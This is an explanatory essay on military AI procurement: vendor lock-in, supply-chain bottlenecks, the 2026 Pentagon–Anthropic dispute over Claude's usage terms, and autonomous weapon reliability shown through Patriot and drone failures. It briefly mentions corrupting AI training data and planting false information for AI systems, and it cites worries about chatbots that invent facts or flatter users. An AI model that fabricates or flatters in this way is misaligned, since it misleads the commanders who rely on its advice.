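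Schimpf told Fortune that Anduril's challenge is whether "we can avoid becoming the thing we're trying to replace." He wants to behave differently from the primes, but a buyer can't use that to estimate the cost of switching away from Lattice. A contract could settle more of the question by giving the government the interface specifications and the right to have other companies maintain the software. A trial in which a competitor's software took over an existing fleet would be even better evidence.

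Lock-in is already common with prime contractors. Blashek notes that money for ships, aircraft, munitions and nuclear weapons mostly goes to programs that have a single supplier or are effectively closed to newcomers. But the military usually depends on a prime contractor for one particular aircraft or missile, while it could come to depend on a company whose software coordinates many kinds of drones for all of them.

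Panter's and FitzGerald's essays both appeared in *Cogs of War*, a section of War on the Rocks that the site describes as a partnership with Booz Allen Hamilton. This means an established contractor helps pay for the section. That doesn't discredit either argument, and FitzGerald's employer invests in newer technology companies.

### Everyone buys from the same small companies

Startups and primes also share a weakness far down the supply chain. In CNAS's *The Invisible Industrial Base* (2026), Jonathan Rue, a partner at the investment firm MVP Ventures and a former Pentagon official, uses rocket motors as an example. L3Harris and Northrop Grumman are the main suppliers, and Anduril, Ursa Major, X-Bow Systems and Firehawk are trying to join them. All six need ammonium perchlorate, a chemical that only one certified American company made in 2020. A second gained certification in 2021, but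 demand still exceeds supply, which limits how many more motors the four new makers can produce.

Venture money does little to fix this. Rue counts only two suppliers among the 100 companies on the Silicon Valley Defense Group's 2025 list, while 30 to 50 companies are developing cheap autonomous systems. Parts makers rarely promise the rapid growth that venture funds want. The Pentagon often doesn't know where the weak points are, because its supply chains typically run five or six levels deep and it can't trace them past the second.

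Rue says the prime contractors have enough money to wait out a late budget, but their small suppliers often don't. A startup without large reserves may have the same trouble. Many newcomers plan to use ordinary commercial parts, though, which could help them avoid some military supply bottlenecks and give the parts makers more customers. Rue wants companies to map their whole supply chain before they win contracts in critical areas, and wants Congress to pay for second sources of important components. Federal spending on the main program for fixing such weaknesses has averaged only about $200 million a year.

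### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A supplier can also limit what the military does with its product, and the government can shut out a supplier that tries. Both happened in 2026 with Anthropic, whose Claude AI models the Pentagon had used since 2024. Anthropic is not a weapons startup, but the military faced the same problem of relying on software that a private company controls.

Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans," according to the court opinion described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January, Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. In February he demanded that Anthropic accept such a term, and the company refused. On March 3 he declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within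 180 days. The label also stops contractors from using Anthropic's models on defense work. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) calls it the first such designation of an American company.

The government argues that commanders answerable to elected leaders should decide how to use military tools. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company." Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons was also stricter than the Pentagon's own policy, which allows them with senior officials' approval. But the department said it didn't intend to use Claude for either purpose Anthropic had ruled out, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. That makes the immediate military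 need for the change less clear, though a commander might still object to asking a vendor's permission later.

Anthropic argues that the government is punishing it for disagreeing, and that the same could happen to any contractor whose views officials dislike, as Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The company's best evidence is that the Pentagon kept pursuing work with it after labeling it a supply-chain risk. Judge Lin, who ruled the designation unlawful in August, wrote that this was inconsistent with "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur," according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

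The Pentagon could have taken the less drastic step of declining to renew Anthropic's contract and buying from a company that accepted its terms. By early March, OpenAI had reached a deal to supply its own tools, according to CNAS's *Anthropic-Pentagon Clash Spotlights the Role of AI in War* (2026). Ending the contract would have protected the department's control over its own systems, but it would have left Claude in contractors' systems, which the government also considered a risk.

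On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon, finding "ample support" for the conclusion that Claude posed a risk covered by a 2018 procurement law. Lin's case, in California, had challenged a designation under a different statute, so the exclusion under the 2018 law stands. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic was weighing its options. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* have advised defense contractors to consider dropping the company's products entirely.

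In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the label and described the harm to Anthropic as "relatively contained," MeriTalk reported. Anthropic has plenty of civilian customers, but a startup that makes only weapons could lose nearly all its American business under the same label, so it would have much less freedom to refuse the Pentagon's terms.

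## How reliable are autonomous weapons, and are they being fielded too fast?

Scharre's *Army of None* makes the best-known case for caution about trusting weapons to choose their own targets. Scharre argues that complicated weapons fail in ways testing misses, that enemies will look for those failures, and that every copy of a weapon has the same flaws. Whether weapons can be trusted this way is a separate question from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which was about who decides how the military may use software.

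### Why Scharre expects accidents

The argument starts from Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents." Perrow studied systems that are complex, meaning their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, meaning one failure sets off the next before people can step in. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off pumps that cooled the reactor. Someone had left a valve in the emergency cooling system closed, and a repair tag hid the warning light. The first chain of failures took 13 seconds. Operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and about two hours to find another valve that had stuck open.

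Software creates many more possible interactions. *Army of None* says the F-35 fighter has 24 million lines of code and that the most rigorously tested programs have 0.1 to 0.5 errors per 1,000 lines. At those rates, the F-35 would have 2,400 to 12,000 errors, though most would probably never matter. In 2007, eight F-22 fighters lost navigation and some communications when they crossed the International Date Line, a problem that testing had missed. They got home by following their tanker aircraft.

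An enemy who finds such a flaw can exploit it until a person notices and fixes it. Scharre's main example is an experiment in which image-recognition software identified meaningless static as animals with more than 99% confidence. That research is more than a decade old, and Scharre's warning against letting neural networks pick targets applied to the networks of 2018. But Scharre's March 2026 essay for CNAS, *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare*, lists newer methods of attack, such as corrupting training data or planting false information for an AI system to find.

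The harm also depends on how much a weapon can do before someone stops it. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) compares two weapons that destroy radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes toward a radar that a person has chosen. The Harpy drone can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If both had the same faulty sensor, the Harpy would have far more chances to find a wrong target, and a reusable drone with several missiles could hit several wrong targets.

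Defenders of autonomy reply that people make mistakes too, so the military should use machines wherever they make fewer. Scharre calls this a red herring because what matters is the damage a failure could cause. That goes too far, since a commander should care about how often a weapon fails as well as how badly. But the average error rate doesn't capture the risk that a thousand drones running the same code could all make the same mistake on the same day, which soldiers rarely do.

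Some organizations run dangerous systems with very few accidents. The US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, then began a strict inspection program and has not lost a submarine certified under it. Scharre accepts this evidence but thinks it won't apply to autonomous weapons, because such organizations rely on daily practice, the absence of an enemy and people who can step in. A fully autonomous weapon in wartime would have none of these. In *Machine Failing* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that flaws in how the military buys and develops software also cause accidents.

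### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Scharre's main military case is the Patriot, the US Army's ground-based defense against missiles and aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a British Tornado jet was descending toward its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as a missile homing in on the battery's radar. The jet wasn't broadcasting the signal that identifies friendly aircraft, and the battery didn't have the codes to read it anyway. The crew's outdated equipment couldn't connect to other units' radars. The system required human approval to fire, and a 22-year-old lieutenant just out of training, with seconds to decide, approved the shot that killed both airmen.

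The Army then told crews to keep their launchers on standby and to manually approve any shot at a radar-seeking missile. The system could still fire automatically at ballistic missiles, which leave little time to react. On April 2, another battery detected a ballistic missile that didn't exist, probably because of interference from a nearby Patriot radar. The commander took the launchers off standby, and the system immediately fired two missiles. They found no ballistic missile, locked onto a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

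Only the second accident clearly supports the claim that testing misses failures. Operational tests had already shown that a Patriot could mistake an aircraft for a radar-seeking missile, but the Army hadn't corrected the fault or taught crews about it. The false track on April 2 was a new problem, and it probably arose because the batteries had lined up along the road to Baghdad instead of spreading out as usual.

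The Patriot's friendly-fire rate looks very different when measured per engagement than per sortie. Of 12 engagements involving Patriots, three were friendly fire, including one in which an American F-16 attacked a Patriot's radar. Army investigators called that rate unacceptable. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the first phase of the war, so Patriots shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 sorties. Peacetime trials could easily miss a failure that rare. In the March 2026 essay, Scharre writes that the military effectively took the Patriot offline for the rest of the invasion after the second shootdown, so the loss of trust deprived it of a weapon that had stopped every Iraqi missile aimed at coalition troops.

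### Would better-trained crews have stopped it?

Army researchers blamed automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a CSET report (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), compares the Patriot with Aegis, the Navy's shipboard equivalent. The two offer nearly the same settings. Crews can identify targets themselves, have the system pick out threats but wait for approval to fire, or let it fire unless someone intervenes.

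The Army and Navy used these settings differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the Patriot's default, and critics said Patriot training stressed "rote drills" over judgment. On Aegis ships, several sailors help identify each aircraft or missile, and a 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for recognizing friendly aircraft might be faulty. *Army of None* adds that an Aegis crew writes its own firing rules before a voyage and tests them with power to the weapons cut off. Only the captain can activate those rules or delegate the authority to do so.

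The Navy's approach failed badly too. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an Aegis ship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Aegis had correctly identified the plane as civilian and climbing, but the crew, in the middle of a gun battle with Iranian boats, reported a descending military aircraft. More trust in the automation might have saved the airliner. Kahn and colleagues conclude that keeping a human in the loop cannot prevent every accident.

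The comparison also can't isolate the effect of training, because Aegis crews use their system every day at sea. John Hawley, the psychologist who led the Army's review, told Scharre that deployed Patriot crews mostly watch their screens and that their exercises are too easy to test their skill.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, puts more of the responsibility on designers in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026). It argues that a weapon's opacity and its vulnerability to deception are largely fixed before an operator uses it, and it wants certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. The group also notes that Patriot and Aegis followed fixed rules, so investigators could trace their failures. That may be much harder with software trained on data.

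### How many tests would be enough?

Suppose a company wants to show that its drone picks the wrong target less than once in 1,000 attacks. If the true error rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the error rate of about 3/n. A hundred trials without an error show only that the rate is probably below 3%. Lowering the bound to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without an error, or about 4,700 with one error.

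If every trial destroyed a $100,000 Switchblade, 3,000 trials would cost $300 million, nearly a third of Replicator's planned budget. At the Drone Dominance Program's average price of $3,700 per drone, they would cost about $11 million. Testers can save money by reusing drones or running simulations, but 3,000 flights over the same range on clear days would provide little evidence of how the drones perform in fog or under jamming. A software update can also undermine the result, because the trials tested the old version. Engineers may have good reasons to think some of the evidence still applies, but they can't determine how much from this calculation.

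Josh Wallin of CNAS proposed ways to improve testing in two 2025 reports. According to a summary by CNAS (2025), the first, *Safe and Effective*, calls for shared simulation tools, early contact between testers and developers, and contracts that require companies to disclose more about how they design their systems. This disclosure matters especially with startups because they have stronger rights over their code, so the Pentagon may have to negotiate for information that testers need.

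Wallin's second report, CNAS's *Lessons in Learning* (2025), examines how systems that each pass their own tests might still fail together. In a hypothetical example, two attack drones from different manufacturers approach the same vehicle. One classifies it as an enemy tank and the other as a friendly troop carrier, both with high confidence, and jamming prevents them from asking a person. Standard connections would let the drones exchange their conclusions but wouldn't settle which one to believe. Wallin therefore wants standards for behavior, like the procedures human operators learn, including how drones stay out of one another's way and line of fire.

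The Pentagon could avoid some of the disagreements Wallin describes by running every drone on one company's software. But that would make the Pentagon more dependent on the company, and any flaw would affect the whole fleet, which is what Scharre fears.

### What has failed so far

Most public evidence of startups' failures comes from news reports. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* described crashes of Anduril's Altius and Ghost drones in November 2025, and an August 2025 Reuters investigation covered accidents with Navy drone boats. The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) reported further problems at Anduril. The AI-written summaries of press coverage in the OECD's *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* describe boats that stopped responding to commands, Navy warnings of possible loss of life, and a fire involving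 an anti-drone system.

| Date | System and setting | What happened | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the war that began in 2022 | Anduril's Ghost, Ukraine | Struggled against Russian electronic warfare | Jamming of satellite navigation |
| January 2025 | Anduril's Ghost X, Army exercise in Germany | Spun out of control and crashed near soldiers | Rotor problem |
| May 2025 | Boats using Anduril's Lattice software, Navy exercise | Stopped responding to commands | Software fault |
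| Weeks before the July collision | BlackSea boat under tow, Navy test | Accelerated suddenly and capsized the support boat | Software failures and human error |
| July 2025 | Saronic and BlackSea boats, Navy test off California | One boat stalled and the other ran into it | Software failures and human error |
| November 2025 | Two Anduril Altius drones, Air Force tests at Eglin, Florida | One fell 8,000 feet and the other spiraled to the ground | None given |

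The rotor problem was mechanical and would have endangered a remotely controlled aircraft just as much. Jamming exposed weak navigation. The boat accidents are more relevant to autonomy, particularly the July collision, which Reuters' source linked to poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and outside autonomous software. That resembles the problem Wallin described two months earlier. None of the six cases involved a weapon choosing the wrong target, so they don't test Scharre's most serious concern.

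No public failure rates exist for comparing startups' autonomous systems with one another or with those of prime contractors. Reuters couldn't determine how many test flights of Anduril's Altius drone had failed. Anduril says the Altius has flown more than 2,000 hours but hasn't said how those flights went.

Anduril replies that it develops weapons by failing in tests. In Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, the company says it runs thousands of tests a year and that the press has picked out a few bad ones. It says it fixed the Ghost X after the January crash and that soldiers then used it successfully in the same exercise. It also acknowledges that several drone boats had to be towed ashore, apparently in the May exercise, and says it corrected the software before testing resumed.

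This is a good defense of a prototype, since a company that never crashed a drone in testing would probably not be testing it hard enough. It is a weaker defense of the Altius, which Anduril had called battle-ready and had been sending to Ukraine since 2023. According to summaries of the Journal's report, Ukrainian forces stopped using the drones because they crashed frequently. Britain's defense ministry, which arranged a later delivery, told Reuters that the Ukrainian navy was satisfied with them.

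Frequent updates also make reliability harder to prove, because each one weakens the evidence from earlier flights. Anduril says one Army brigade flew the Ghost X on nearly 400 sorties. Even if none had failed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1 in 130 sorties. That might be acceptable for a surveillance drone, but much less so for a weapon that selects its own targets. Anduril endorses the view that an "85 percent solution" now is better than a perfect one that arrives too late, but whether it is better depends heavily on what happens in the other 15%.

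### Is testing keeping up?

In *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre argues that rivalry between states tempts them to cut corners on safety. His earlier article, *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), explains that this can happen without a true arms race, because governments that believe they are in one may shorten testing and deploy unsafe systems. Yet *Reimagining Democracy's Defense*, a review of *Four Battlegrounds*, points out that Scharre also wants the United States to compete harder with China.

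Scharre tries to reconcile the two positions in the March 2026 essay, writing that the Pentagon needs to adopt AI faster and that its recent AI strategy is right to focus on speed. As in the later Foreign Affairs essay, Scharre blames the delay on bureaucracy and military culture, not ethical concerns, so dropping safety rules would save little time. Scharre adds that "AI assurance processes," which are meant to show that a system does what it should, "will need to catch up." In the essay, Scharre doesn't say whether the military should hold a weapon back if those processes lag behind.

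Since 2025 the Pentagon has reduced its capacity for such checks. In May of that year, Hegseth ordered cuts to the office that independently oversees operational testing, leaving it with 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. Congress was also considering looser rules, and Gledhill warned in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* that the year's defense bill would roll back requirements to test whether products work as contractors promise. Supporters said the changes would improve efficiency and speed up innovation. These steps make it harder to catch problems, especially if investors are also pressing companies to overpromise, but no public evidence yet links the steps to a particular accident.

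The war in Ukraine offers less evidence about autonomous weapons than one might expect from the huge number of drones used there. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in October 2025, Scharre said that people still controlled most of those drones remotely and that the drones weren't cooperating. Reuters found the same of Ukraine's sea drones, which cost close to $250,000 each. The US Navy wants boats that move in swarms without human command, at up to a few million dollars each. Ukraine's success against the Russian fleet with cheap explosive boats doesn't show that the Navy's more ambitious version will work.

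Scharre expects it will take decades for combat to become too fast for people to control. Militaries may not want to give up that control, but a rival with faster weapons could push them into it.

### How autonomous is it?

In *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, an October 2026 Council on Foreign Relations article, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that people should ask how autonomous a weapon is, rather than whether it is autonomous at all. Both have worked on these issues at the Pentagon, and Kahn also co-wrote the CSET report on automation bias. They say people use the same words for anything from a cruise missile that can fly without GPS to a robot that decides whom to kill, and that this confusion contributed to the Pentagon's break with Anthropic.

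Horowitz and Kahn define autonomy as the discretion a weapon has in selecting and engaging targets, and they distinguish weapons from software, such as Maven, that recommends targets to commanders. Most weapons need narrow programs that can run on a small onboard computer. Horowitz and Kahn doubt that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, would currently add much, and they say these models would greatly increase the testing required. If they are right, Scharre's worries about chatbots that invent facts or flatter their users apply more to the advice commanders receive than to the drones themselves. Bad advice could still lead a person to approve the wrong target.

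Measuring autonomy by degree fits the comparison of the HARM and the Harpy. Testers could ask how large an area a weapon searches, how long it searches, and how many shots it can take before someone can intervene, then demand more evidence as those numbers rise. A scale is harder to write into law. The Senate's draft defense bill for the coming year contains dozens of pages of rules on autonomous weapons and military AI, which Horowitz and Kahn see as a product of the confusion. But any rule that requires special approval needs a cutoff, and Directive 3000.09 sets one with a yes-or-no definition.
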